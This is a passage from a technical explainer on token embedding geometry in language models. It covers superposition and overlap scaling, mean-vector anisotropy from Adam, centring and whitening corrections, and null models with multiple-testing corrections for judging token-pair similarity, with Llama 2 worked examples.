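The variance of the absolute overlaps can be used to tell this arrangement from a random one, but their average square can't. In an equiangular tight frame, the absolute overlaps are all equal, so their variance is zero. For random vectors, the variance is about 0.36/m. In most of the trained networks, the variance among the long vectors was much lower than in a matching set of random vectors, which is good evidence that training had spread the overlap more evenly than chance would. The exceptions were networks trained on data with very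 uneven feature frequencies.

These networks were in strong superposition because the training procedure pushed them into it. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, a follow-up with two of the same authors, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) studied how the number of represented features depends on the width m. They used 10,000 equally common features, of which about 50 were active at a time. Narrow networks always represented more than m features but not all of them, and the vectors of the rest shrank almost to zero. Wider networks represented more features, and the width needed to represent all of them grew roughly as E log(n/E), where E is the average number of active features. The loss fell as 1/m only beyond that width.

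Guo and colleagues predicted these losses by approximating interference as random noise with a variance set by the Welch minimum. When features far outnumber dimensions, this minimum approaches 1/m, the value for random vectors. The approximation reproduced the trained losses well, so the 1/m decline doesn't require a special arrangement of the vectors.

The approximation failed when the features had unequal frequencies. It predicted that inequality would have no effect in the wide networks, but the trained losses fell as inequality increased. Common features took up more of the space and had less interference. In this case the arrangement did affect the loss, because it determined how much each feature overlapped with the others.

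### Overlap in trained language models

To compare the toy model with real ones, Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature and its unembedding vector as the feature's vector. They examined four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), with sizes from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They scaled each vector to length 1, then calculated the absolute cosine for every pair. They do not describe subtracting the average vector first. They used the mean and variance of these values to calculate the mean squared overlap, which they report falls roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width. In the appendix, they call the data "quite noisy" and say that they did not fit a line.

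Random vectors also have a mean squared overlap of 1/m, so this pattern is not evidence that training arranged the vectors. An untrained model with a random output matrix would show the same decline. A perfect arrangement would reach the Welch minimum, but even for OPT-66b, the widest model in the comparison, that is only 18% below the random value, given its 9,216 dimensions and about 50,000 tokens. A difference that small would be hard to see in noisy data covering a wide range of widths.

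Liu and colleagues observe that no token's output vector has a length near zero, and conclude that language models are in strong superposition. An untrained matrix would also have no vectors with lengths near zero.

Other measurements put the overlap in some trained models well above 1/m. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for input and output, so the cosines that Luisto reports also apply to its output vectors. Their mean of 0.27 and standard deviation of 0.054 imply a mean squared cosine of 0.076, about 58 times 1/768. For Llama 2, which was not in the comparison, Wray's average absolute inner product for the output dictionary corresponds to a cosine of about 0.04. The mean squared cosine is at least the square of that average, about 0.0016, which is more than six times 1/4,096.

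A high average cosine could also distort the comparison between widths. Guha found high averages mostly in small models. If the average falls as models get wider, the mean squared overlap will fall too, whether or not the remaining overlap follows the 1/m rule.

The spread of overlaps would be a better test, but Liu and colleagues compare it with random vectors only in the toy networks. Jia and colleagues' figures for the input embeddings of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct allow a rough check on a real model. If the cosines follow a bell curve, the variance of their absolute values is about two and a half times that of random vectors. The toy networks suggest it should be smaller than that of random vectors, because the overlaps of their long vectors were less spread out than random ones when the exponent α was about 1, the value Liu and colleagues measured for token frequencies.

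The losses of real models support the theory indirectly. Liu and colleagues evaluated the four model families on four text collections. They fitted the decline in loss with width using a single exponent and a separate constant for each combination of family and collection. The exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04. But wider models in these families also tend to have more layers, so overlap between vectors may not explain the whole decline.

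In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) later separated the effects of width and depth by fitting a formula with one term proportional to 1/width and another to 1/depth. The formula fitted the losses of the Pythia and Chinchilla models well, although Liu and Gore consider the Pythia evidence on width less conclusive because those models cover a limited range of sizes. They report no new measurements of overlap. Shi and colleagues conclude that the original output-matrix measurements support a particular interpretation of that matrix but do not show what causes the loss to fall throughout the network.

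Training on language can also keep some overlaps well above the minimum. Overlaps cause errors in the toy networks with independent features, but words in text are related. Liu and colleagues point out that both "cats" and "dogs" can follow "I like", so training tends to move their output vectors closer together. They therefore expect the average inner product between output vectors to be slightly positive.

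## Why is the background of trained embeddings shifted and wider than chance predicts?

In some trained models, the average inner product is well above zero. GPT-J, an open model with 50,257 tokens and 4,096 dimensions, has token embeddings with lengths close to 2. If these embeddings pointed in random directions, they would nearly cancel out, and their average would be a vector about 0.009 long. GPT-J's average vector is 1.72 long.

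Two GPT-J tokens picked at random therefore have an average inner product of about 1.72², or 2.95, and a cosine of about 0.74. That cosine is about 47 standard deviations above zero under the null model of random directions. The claim that "most inner products are close to zero" can be true of this model only after subtracting the average vector from each embedding.

### The common mean vector

Let μ be the average of all the vectors in a dictionary, and let rᵢ be what remains of token i's vector after subtracting it, so that vᵢ = μ + rᵢ. The inner product of two tokens then splits into four parts:

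vᵢ · vⱼ = μ · μ + μ · rᵢ + μ · rⱼ + rᵢ · rⱼ

The term μ · μ is the same for every pair. μ · rᵢ depends only on token i and shifts all of that token's inner products equally. This can turn the token into a hub, a vector that appears among the nearest neighbours of unusually many others. Only rᵢ · rⱼ depends on the specific pair of tokens.

The remainders add up to zero, so every term except μ · μ averages to zero over the whole dictionary. The average inner product is therefore the squared length of the mean vector.

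In GPT-J the remainders are about 1 long and roughly at right angles to μ, since 1.72² + 1² is close to 2². Subtracting μ from both vectors therefore lowers a typical inner product by about 2.95. A pair with a raw cosine of 0.80 has an inner product of 3.20, which drops to 0.25, giving a new cosine of about 0.25. A pair with a raw cosine of 0.70 ends up with a cosine of about −0.15.

Subtracting the mean μ from every vector (centring) makes the average inner product zero in any dictionary, so a zero average after centring is not evidence that most tokens are unrelated.

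### How training moves the mean

Token embeddings point in similar directions mostly because they share a common shift away from the origin. Researchers first thought that the embeddings crowded into a narrow cone, as *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) recounts, but later work found that they spread almost evenly around their own mean. In the smallest GPT-2, the mean vector is 0.52 times as long as the average token vector. The square of that ratio, 0.27, matches the average cosine that Luisto reports for GPT-2.

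The leading explanation starts from the output layer. A model turns its scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. Suppose the internal state is h, the model gives token i a probability pᵢ, and the correct next token is t. One step of training then changes the output vectors as follows, up to a constant factor:

- the vector of the correct token t moves by (1 − p_t)h, towards h
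- the vector of every other token i moves by −pᵢh, away from h

At each training step, the embedding of every token except the correct one moves away from the same h, which researchers call the common enemy effect. Rare tokens are seldom correct, so nearly every step moves their embeddings away from that step's h.

*Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) shows that this explanation is incomplete. The probabilities add up to 1, so the step towards h exactly balances all the steps away from it. Plain gradient descent therefore moves the individual vectors without changing their mean.

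The balance fails under Adam, the optimizer that most language models use. Adam divides each parameter's step by a running measure of the size of that parameter's recent gradients. This measure is smaller for rare tokens, so their steps are relatively larger. Suppose three tokens should move by 0.5h, −0.3h and −0.2h, which adds up to zero. If the last token is rare and Adam triples its step, the total becomes −0.4h and the mean moves away from h.

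Adam also enlarges a rare token's step towards h the few times that token is correct. The argument therefore establishes that the mean can move, but measuring how far requires an experiment.

Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained pairs of models that differed only in how Adam treated the embeddings. One model in each pair used standard Adam, and the other used their variant, Coupled Adam, which divides every token's step by the same vocabulary-wide average. All the models used one matrix for input and output. The table shows three of the pairs. Its average cosines are calculated by assuming that the vectors have similar lengths.

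| Model size and training data | Adam version | Length of mean ÷ average length | Implied average cosine | Correlation with human similarity ratings | Correlation of length with token frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million parameters, 20 billion tokens | standard | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.05 | −0.66 |
| | coupled | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| 760 million parameters, 20 billion tokens | standard | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.03 | −0.64 |
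| | coupled | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| 2.6 billion parameters, 210 billion tokens | standard | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.54 | −0.52 |
| | coupled | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |

Changing this one feature of the optimizer removed most of the shift, which is strong evidence that unequal step sizes caused it in these models. Training the smallest model's embeddings with plain gradient descent and momentum also kept the mean near zero. Some shift remained in the larger models even with Coupled Adam. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect the remaining shift comes from sharing one matrix between input and output, but did not test this.

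The gain in agreement with human ratings is harder to interpret. The models were scored by raw cosines, so simply centring the standard embeddings might also produce part of the gain. The effect on prediction was small: in the largest pair of models, the test loss was 2.131 with standard Adam and 2.129 with Coupled Adam. A shift can apparently make cosines much less useful to a researcher while hardly affecting the model's predictions.

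### Models without a large shift

In *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, Machina and Mercer (2024) found little shift in the Pythia models with at least 410 million parameters, which have separate input and output matrices. To measure isotropy, they took a direction c of length 1 and summed e^(c·v) over all the vectors v in a matrix. They repeated this for a set of directions and divided the smallest sum by the largest, so a matrix whose vectors are spread perfectly evenly scores 1. The output matrices of these larger Pythia models scored between 0.73 and 0.82, and their input matrices scored close to 1.

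This score also depends on the vectors' lengths. If every vector were identical and 0.1 long, all the cosines would be 1, yet the score would be about 0.90. A high score for short vectors is therefore weak evidence that their cosines centre on zero. The score can also be low when the mean vector is relatively short. In Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk's experiments, increasing the step size for the embeddings lowered the score from 0.97 to 0.01, although the mean vector's length never exceeded 6% of the average token vector's length.

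Separate input and output matrices do not guarantee an even output matrix. GPT-NeoX-20B also has separate matrices, but its output matrix scored clearly lower for evenness than those of the large Pythia models. In the smallest Pythia model, which has 70 million parameters, the output matrix became less even early in training, then more even until a third of the way through, and then steadily less even until it was almost completely anisotropic.

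Machina and Mercer point out that pushes away from different internal states can cancel if those states have no common direction. A bias vector b could supply such a direction, because the last normalization step in these models adds the same b to every internal state. The large Pythia models had the smallest b of the models they compared, and b grew in the smallest Pythia as that model became less isotropic. This correlation fits the explanation but does not show which change caused the other.

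*Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) proposes a different cause, the attention mechanism. However, it measures the internal states that a model computes from a text, so its measurements alone cannot explain why the vectors stored in a token matrix have a common mean.

The output-layer explanation also doesn't account for the shift in Llama 2's input embeddings. When the input and output matrices are separate, as in Llama 2, an input vector receives a gradient only when its token occurs in the text, so the softmax does not push all the other input vectors away from the hidden state h.

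GPT-J's large mean vector may simply come from a bias added to the embeddings when the model was converted. In the Hugging Face forum post *Should gpt-j-6B model's embedding layer have bias?*, Xiao noted that the original training code built the embedding layer from a component that adds a bias by default, while the converted version has no bias. If the conversion added this bias to every row of the embedding matrix, every token's embedding would contain the same extra vector. Xiao was asking about a possible bug and did not test this explanation.

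The size of the shift can differ greatly even among recent models, so it can't be assumed for a given model. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compared six and found that GPT-OSS-120B had about 60 times the anisotropy of the next-highest model.

### Token frequency and vector length

Rare tokens can resemble one another just because they are rare. BERT's vocabulary includes 994 reserved slots that never occurred in training, either as input or as the correct answer, so they have no meaning that a rare word could share. Every output update therefore pushed them away from some internal state. Their average cosine with a group of very common tokens is 0.27, and with a group of rare tokens it is 0.63.

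A token's frequency also affects the length of its vector. In Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk's models, rarer tokens tended to have longer vectors when trained with standard Adam, but shorter ones when the same architecture was trained on the same text with Coupled Adam. Ranking pairs by raw inner product would therefore favour rare tokens in one model and common tokens in the other, regardless of what the words mean.

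Cosines can also depend on word frequency. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) took pairs of sentences containing the same word and compared the vectors BERT computed for that word in each. They chose the cosine cutoff that best predicted whether people judged the word to have the same meaning in both sentences. For the most frequent words, people judged the meaning to be the same in 54% of pairs, but only 25% of pairs had a cosine above the cutoff.

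The effect persisted after they controlled for the number of dictionary senses and for whether the word had the same form in both sentences, and a simple correction did not remove it. In a second dataset, adding frequency to a regression that predicted human ratings raised the explained variance only from 44.3% to 44.6%. These vectors depend on context, so the numbers do not apply to a token embedding matrix, but the results show that one cutoff can be too strict for common words even when it suits rarer ones.

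### The spread after centring

Even after centring, the inner products of trained embeddings usually vary more than those of random vectors, because a trained dictionary uses some directions more than others.

To measure this, we rotate the axes so that the coordinates of the remainders are uncorrelated across the dictionary. The variances along the axes are then the eigenvalues λ₁ to λ_d of the remainders' covariance matrix. We draw two remainders, r and s, independently from the dictionary.

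1. The square of r · s is the sum of r_a r_b s_a s_b over all pairs of axes a and b.
2. Because r and s are independent, each term averages to the average of r_a r_b times the average of s_a s_b. This is λ_a² when a and b are the same axis, and zero otherwise. The variance of r · s is therefore Σλ², the sum of the squared eigenvalues.
3. The average squared length of a remainder is Σλ. If lengths vary little, the variance of the cosine is about Σλ²/(Σλ)².

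For d equal eigenvalues this variance is 1/d, the value for random directions. In general it is 1/D, where

D = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

is the effective dimension, the number of equally used dimensions that would give the same spread. The standard deviation of the cosines is 1/√D.

A single dominant direction can greatly reduce D even if it accounts for only a small share of the variance. Suppose that one of 4,096 directions accounts for 5% of the variance and the others share the rest equally. Then 1/D is 0.05² + 0.95²/4,095, so D falls from 4,096 to about 370, and the standard deviation of the cosines rises from 0.016 to 0.052.

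### The effective dimension of Llama 2's dictionaries

Wray estimated an "effective rank" for each Llama 2 dictionary as 1/A², where A is the average absolute inner product. For the input dictionary, A is 0.027, which gives an estimate of about 1,400. The formula uses A as if it were the standard deviation of the inner products.

Because 81% of the values are positive, a normal curve fitted to them is not centred on zero. A normal curve with this positive share and the same A has a mean of 0.022 and a standard deviation of 0.025, which gives an effective dimension of about 1,600. If the curve were centred on zero, A would be √(2/π), or about 0.80, of the standard deviation, and the estimate would be 2/(πA²), or about 870.

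The calculation must also account for the squared lengths, which average 1.1. The mean vector contributes about 0.02 of this, leaving 1.08 for the remainders. Dividing the standard deviation by 1.08 gives 0.023, so the effective dimension becomes about 1,900. The table applies the same calculations to both dictionaries.

| Method | Input dictionary | Output dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Wray's 1/A² | 1,400 | 430 |
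| Normal curve centred on zero | 870 | 280 |
| Normal curve with the observed positive share | 1,600 | 540 |
| The same, corrected for vector length | 1,900 | 720 |

Wray's estimate for the input dictionary was fairly close because two errors partly cancelled. Using A in place of the standard deviation raised the estimate, and ignoring the shift lowered it.

The corrected values are still approximate. The raw inner products also vary because of μ · rᵢ and μ · rⱼ, so the remainders alone may have a higher effective dimension. The long right tail, which a normal curve omits, has the opposite effect. Calculating an exact value requires the eigenvalues.

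Wray plotted the singular values of both matrices, which measure how strongly the dictionary uses each direction, and found that they decline gradually, with no sharp cutoff. An effective dimension of 1,900 therefore does not mean that the other 2,200 dimensions are empty. Comparing this decline with the one random-matrix theory predicts for noise is a separate test.

The shift and the extra width greatly change how surprising a given value is. If the embeddings pointed in random directions, probably none of Wray's input values would be above 0.1. A normal curve with mean 0.022 and standard deviation 0.025 predicts about 42,000 values above 0.1, roughly a tenth of the number Wray found. It still predicts none above 0.2, although it is unreliable that far from the mean, especially if a few directions dominate.

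### Is there a single correct inner product?

The calculations so far have used the ordinary inner product of the stored embeddings. Some changes to those embeddings alter every cosine without altering any of the model's predictions.

The simplest change adds the same vector c to every output vector. This changes every token's score by the same amount, h · c, which the softmax cancels, so the probabilities stay the same. The mean of an output dictionary therefore has no effect on predictions. In Llama 2's output dictionary, 82% of inner products are positive, and such a shift could change that share to 50% or 100%.

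Whether input vectors can also be shifted without changing the model's output depends on the architecture. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token's input vector, so subtracting μ from every input vector and adding it to every position vector leaves the sum unchanged. Llama 2 does not add position vectors, so its mean cannot be moved this way.

Stretching can change cosines too. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) states the general case, in which all scores stay the same if an invertible matrix A multiplies every output vector and the inverse of its transpose multiplies every internal state. In the toy model, halving the third coordinate of every output vector turns "cup" into (2, 1, 1) and "tax" into (1, 2, −1), which raises their cosine from 0 to 0.5. Doubling the third coordinate of h then restores every score.

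A real model can have a stretch of this kind without any effect on its output. In many models, the last normalization step multiplies each coordinate of h by its own learned factor. If the output matrix is separate from the input matrix, halving one of its columns and doubling the matching factor (and bias, if there is one) leaves the model's function unchanged. The input matrix can be rescaled less freely, because stretching the whole internal space would change the lengths that the normalization steps divide by.

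*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024) raised this problem for matrix-factorization models, which recommendation systems use to represent customers and items. These models approximate a table of data with the product of two smaller matrices. Multiplying a column of one matrix by some number and dividing the matching column of the other by the same number leaves their product unchanged but can change the cosines between items, so those cosines can be arbitrary.

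*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) replies that the training objective is at fault and proves that the ambiguity disappears if the embeddings have length 1 during training. This defence doesn't cover the dictionaries discussed here, because their vectors vary in length. Scaling the vectors to length 1 after training doesn't undo a stretch that training introduced.

In practice, training settles on one set of numbers. For example, a penalty on the size of both matrices favours one scaling of each column. This makes the cosines less arbitrary, but the scaling comes from the penalty and need not reflect meaning.

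### The causal inner product

*Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) explains Park and colleagues' proposal for choosing an inner product based on the structure of concepts. A concept with two values, such as male and female, corresponds to the difference between the output vectors of matching words. Two concepts are causally separable if each can change without the other, as a word's gender and its language can. An inner product is causal if it makes the directions of every two causally separable concepts orthogonal.

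Their concrete version uses the covariance matrix C of the output vectors over the vocabulary and defines the inner product of a and b as

aᵀ C⁻¹ b.

*When Language Representations Interact* (2026) gives an equivalent procedure, which multiplies every vector by C^(−1/2) (called whitening) and then takes ordinary inner products.

This choice solves the stretching problem. If A multiplies every output vector, then a and b become Aa and Ab, and C becomes ACAᵀ. In the product (Aa)ᵀ(ACAᵀ)⁻¹(Ab), each A cancels against its inverse, leaving aᵀC⁻¹b. The result is useful for more than comparing words. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), the aim of this inner product was to unify three definitions of what it means for a model to represent a concept linearly, one of which is that a simple linear readout can measure the concept.

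But other inner products are invariant too. C counts every token in the vocabulary equally, so a fragment that almost never occurs has as much influence as "the". Weighting tokens by frequency would give a different covariance matrix and a different inner product, also unaffected by stretching. Another option is to place the covariance matrix of the internal states h between two output vectors, which gives the covariance of the two tokens' scores across a set of texts. This is closer to how the model uses the vectors, but it depends on the texts.

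The proposal also concerns directions between words, such as the one from "king" to "queen". It does not guarantee that the vectors of two unrelated tokens will be orthogonal.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the usual claims about linear representation do not require an inner product, but some of the evidence researchers choose for them does. Ranking directions by explained variance requires one, for example, while subtracting one group's average vector from another's gives a direction without one. On this view, researchers must first say which transformations would leave a claim unchanged. A claim about output probabilities should hold under any shift or stretch that preserves those probabilities, but the raw cosine between output vectors can change under such transformations.

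### What each correction can destroy

Centring is the mildest correction. Centring an output dictionary cannot change the model's predictions, so a value that disappears after centring had no effect on them. Centring the smallest GPT-2's embeddings raises the average correlation between raw inner products and human ratings from 0.59 to 0.66 across four sets of word pairs. With cosines, the correlation rises only from 0.647 to 0.650. For one version of BERT, it falls from 0.62 to 0.60.

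The mean also depends on which tokens the vocabulary contains. If many of them come from one script, μ is closer to those tokens, and subtracting μ makes them look less alike. Some tokens in GPT-J lie only 0.06 from μ, so scaling what is left after subtraction to length 1 multiplies it, along with any error in μ, by about 17. Centring also removes only a shift. Machina and Mercer found that it hardly improved the isotropy score of Falcon-7B, so that model's vectors must be uneven in some other way.

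A stronger correction also removes the top principal components, the directions along which the centred vectors vary most. According to *Kronecker Embeddings*, Mu and Viswanath proposed it in 2018 after finding that these directions encoded frequency more than meaning. In the earlier example, where one direction accounts for 5% of the variance, removing that direction would raise the effective dimension from about 370 to 4,095. A version of this method raises the correlation between the smallest GPT-2's cosines and the same human ratings from 0.65 to 0.68.

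Those ratings measure similarity of meaning, but a model also has to account for how common words are. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, compared predictions with and without the bias b in the last normalization step and found that this vector adjusts predictions for word frequency. In every context, it adds b · uᵢ to the score of the token with output vector uᵢ. A researcher who removes, as background, the directions in which output vectors differ by frequency could therefore remove the differences in b · uᵢ between tokens, which the model uses for every prediction. The top directions may also separate scripts or parts of speech, so they may hold real associations.

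Whitening goes further by rescaling every direction to the same variance, which strengthens directions that the model barely uses. In Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk's Coupled Adam models, whose means were small, the weakest direction had 1.5% to 7% of the strength of the strongest. Whitening would magnify it 14 to 67 times relative to the strongest. If the weak directions contain mostly noise, that noise would then count as much as what the model learned.

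Whitening also makes all the eigenvalues equal, so any dictionary with 4,096 dimensions and enough tokens ends up with an effective dimension of 4,096. If the whitened vectors have similar lengths, the standard deviation of their cosines must be close to 1/64, as it is for random directions. A match with chance after whitening therefore results from the procedure, and we can't use it to tell whether the extra width was noise or a pattern in the language.

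## How is a pair tested against its background?

To test a pair of tokens, a researcher compares its inner product with the values that unrelated tokens would produce in the same dictionary. This takes five steps.

1. Subtract the common mean vector from every token vector, then scale what is left to length 1, so that inner products become cosines.
2. Choose a null model and work out how often it produces cosines of each size.
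3. Convert each pair's cosine into a p-value, the probability that the null model would produce a value at least as large.
4. Lower the p-value that counts as significant to allow for the number of pairs.
5. Look at the pairs that pass and ask what, apart from meaning, could have made them similar.

Rows close to zero should be removed before the first step. Quemy (2026), in *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings*, found 485 of them in the input matrix of GLM-4.7, a large open model. They all point the same way, so scaling them to length 1 puts them at a single point, where they fill all five nearest-neighbour places of the tokens around them. Centring first would not help, because subtracting the mean vector μ from a row close to zero leaves a row close to −μ.

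For random directions, the p-value in step 3 has an exact formula, which Huang and colleagues write as a regularized incomplete beta function, a standard function in statistical software. Other null models usually require simulation. If r out of R simulated cosines are at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is (r + 1)/(R + 1), the formula that *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) uses for its permutation tests. Adding 1 to both numbers avoids a p-value of zero, which no finite simulation could justify. The strictest correction for Llama 2 requires p-values near 10⁻¹⁰. Reaching them takes about ten billion simulated cosines, the number of pairs in 20 complete simulated dictionaries.

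### Four null models

The result depends heavily on which features of the real matrix the null model keeps.

| Null model | What it keeps | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Random sphere | the number of tokens and dimensions | everything else |
| Gaussian with the matrix's own covariance | the mean vector and how strongly the dictionary uses each direction | clusters and unusual individual tokens |
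| Shuffled coordinates | the exact set of values in each coordinate | all relations between coordinates |
| Empirical null | the centre and width of the measured cosines | their tails |

The random sphere is the easiest to reject, since a shared mean vector or a few dominant directions are enough.

The Gaussian null accounts for both the mean and the uneven use of directions. The researcher draws each simulated vector from a multivariate normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real rows, then centres and scales it in the same way. A pair that stands out against these vectors is more similar than those two factors can explain. However, broad categories also shape the covariance. If thousands of tokens share a script and one direction separates them from the rest, the simulated vectors vary along that direction too, so part of the similarity within the script counts as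 background.

To shuffle coordinates, the researcher permutes the values in each column of the matrix among the tokens, independently of the other columns. This preserves extreme values that a Gaussian would smooth away, but the result depends on the choice of axes. In the earlier example, one direction accounts for 5% of the variance. If that direction lies along a single coordinate, it survives the shuffle and the effective dimension stays at about 370, but if it is spread evenly over all the coordinates, the shuffle destroys it and the effective dimension rises to about 4,096. Rotating the model's internal space would turn one case into the other without changing what the model does.

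In *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, Hu (2026) applied the Gaussian and shuffled nulls to the input embeddings of six open models. Hu linked two tokens when their cosine exceeded a cutoff, and chose a separate cutoff for each simulated dictionary so that it had as many links as the real one. The comparison therefore covers how the links are arranged but not how large the cosines are.

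In every model, a few tokens had very many links. The Gaussian null produced a comparable tail of highly linked tokens, so this pattern alone is not evidence of learning. But trained embeddings also form many small clusters, which neither null reproduces. The largest connected group contained 2–13% of the vocabulary in the real models, compared with 17–55% under the Gaussian null and 36–83% under the shuffled null.

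The empirical null estimates the background from the cosines themselves, so it needs no simulation. Efron (2007) developed the method in *Size, power and false discovery rates*, using experiments that measure thousands of genes at once. If most genes are unaffected, the centre of the histogram of scores consists almost entirely of null cases, so a normal curve fitted there describes the null. In an HIV dataset of 7,680 genes, the fitted curve had a standard deviation of 0.75 where theory predicted 1, so a score of 3 was four standard deviations from the centre. In Llama 2's input dictionary, by contrast, the background is wider than the random sphere predicts.

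Efron assumes that at least 90% of cases are null and that their distribution is normal. The first assumption may be less safe for words than for genes. If weak associations are widespread, they sit in the centre of the histogram and the fit counts them as background. *Conformalized Multiple Testing under Unknown Null Distribution with Symmetric Errors* (2025) replaces the second assumption with a weaker one, that the distribution is symmetric. Symmetry also allows a quick check that anyone with the matrix could do by counting pairs. The input values in Llama 2 centre on about 0.022, so the number of unrelated pairs above 0.1 should match the number below −0.056, which is equally far from the centre.

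### Correcting for the number of pairs

Let m be the number of pairs. The Bonferroni correction accepts a pair only if

p ≤ α/m.

Each unrelated pair then has a probability of at most α/m of passing, so the probability that any of them passes is at most α. This bound comes from adding the probabilities, so it holds however the pairs depend on one another. Holm's version tests the smallest p-value against α/m, the next against α/(m − 1), and so on. The change makes almost no difference when m is in the hundreds of millions.

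Someone who wants a long list of associations can usually tolerate some errors, and then the false discovery rate is a better target. Cai (2008), in *Comment*, defines it as the expected share of false positives among the accepted cases, counted as zero when the test accepts none. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ kq/m,

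and accepts the k pairs with the smallest p-values. If every pair were unrelated, about m · p₍ₖ₎ of them would have a p-value this small. The condition therefore says that the number expected by chance, divided by the number observed, is at most q.

Efron gives an example from a comparison of 6,033 genes in men with and without prostate cancer. The null model predicted that 2.71 unaffected genes would score at least 3.3, and 28 genes scored that high. The estimated false discovery rate is 2.71/28, or about 10%.

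That figure is an average over the list. The local false discovery rate is the probability that a case with a particular score z is null:

fdr(z) = p₀f₀(z) / f(z),

where p₀ is the share of all cases that are null, f₀ is the density of their scores, and f is the density of all scores. In the same data, the genes with scores of −3.39 or lower had an average false discovery rate of 10.5%, but the local rate was 20% at −3.39 and only 1% at −4.4. Efron suggests reporting cases with a local rate of at most 20%. The usual practice, according to Cai, is to choose the list with a method such as Benjamini–Hochberg and then use the local rate to judge its individual members.

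A strict cutoff also misses many real effects. Efron's estimate of p₀ implies that about 410 of the 6,033 genes were affected, but only 51 had a local rate of 20% or lower. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence that a case is null.

### The Llama 2 numbers

Wray's counts for the input dictionary of Llama 2 use raw inner products of uncentred vectors, so they allow only an approximate test. For all 512 million pairs, a Bonferroni correction at the 5% level requires a p-value of at most 9.8 × 10⁻¹¹, which corresponds to about 6.4 standard deviations above the mean on a normal curve.

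For random directions on the sphere, the cutoff is a cosine of about 0.10, or an inner product of about 0.11 at the average length of these vectors. For the normal background fitted earlier to Wray's averages, the cutoff is an inner product of 0.022 + 6.4 × 0.025, or about 0.18. All of Wray's 15,540 values above 0.2 pass both tests, while an inner product of 0.12 or 0.15 would pass only the first.

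Controlling the false discovery rate accepts more pairs. The normal background accounts for about 42,000 of the 470,000 values above 0.1, so roughly 9% of them would be false. Benjamini–Hochberg with q at 10% would accept them all. With q at 5%, the cutoff depends on counts between 0.1 and 0.2 that Wray did not report. If those counts fall exponentially, the cutoff is about 0.105. On the same assumption, the local false discovery rate at exactly 0.1 is about 36%, so pairs just above 0.1 are much less reliable than the average pair above 0.1.

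These results depend on the accuracy of the fitted curve. *Estimating the Null and the Proportion of non-Null effects* warns that even a seemingly negligible error in the null can greatly change the outcome. For example, widening the Llama 2 background by 5% raises the number of pairs expected above 0.1 from 42,000 to about 70,000, and the false share from 9% to 15%.

The shape of the tail matters even more. An inner product is a sum of products of coordinates, and the product of two normal variables has much heavier tails than a normal variable. The sum is still close to normal when thousands of directions contribute equally, but not when one direction dominates. A single direction with 1.7% of the variance would lower Llama 2's effective dimension from 4,096 to the 1,900 estimated earlier. The table compares this case to a normal background and to Student's t-distribution with five degrees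 of freedom, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. All three have the same mean and standard deviation, and all values are calculated.

| Shape of the background | Expected above 0.1 (470,000 found) | False share | Expected above 0.2 (15,540 found) | False share | Bonferroni cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 42,000 | 9% | none | 0% | 0.18 |
| One dominant direction | 210,000 | 45% | 600 | 4% | 0.41 |
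| Student's t | 250,000 | 53% | 6,300 | 41% | none possible |

With Student's t, the Bonferroni cutoff would be an inner product of about 3, but two vectors of length 1.05 can't have an inner product above about 1.1. The Bonferroni cutoff depends on the part of the tail where the data are least informative.

Wray's plot of singular values declines gradually, which makes a single dominant direction unlikely. But the background could still have heavy tails because some tokens have a wider spread of inner products than others. Simulating the Gaussian null from the actual covariance matrix would show how much of the tail comes from uneven directions. Until someone does this, the values above 0.2 have much stronger support than those just above 0.1, about half of which could be background.

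### Pairs that share a token

Many of Wray's values share a token, so they are not independent, but the expected count is still usable. Efron points out that dividing the expected number by the observed number requires neither independence nor identical null distributions, as long as the null describes the average unrelated case. In *Rejoinder*, Efron (2008) adds that false discovery rates are essentially ratios of expectations, so correlation introduces relatively little bias.

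Correlation makes the estimate less precise. If all of Wray's values were independent, the count of 470,000 would have a standard error of about 690, or 0.15%. But if the number of partners above 0.1 varies between tokens with a standard deviation equal to its mean of 290, the average over 1,600 tokens has a standard error of 290/√1,600, or about 7. That is 2.5% of the mean, so the relative uncertainty is 17 times as large.

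A researcher can measure this by resampling whole tokens, each with all its pairs, instead of resampling individual pairs. Jia and colleagues did this when testing how much noise they could add to a token embedding before another token became the closest match. They drew 4,096 tokens with replacement, 1,000 times, keeping all of each token's measurements together.

Benjamini–Hochberg guarantees its error rate for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence. A stricter version works under any dependence, but it divides q by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m. For 512 million pairs this sum is about 20.6, so a 5% target becomes 0.24%.

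### Why one cutoff does not suit every token

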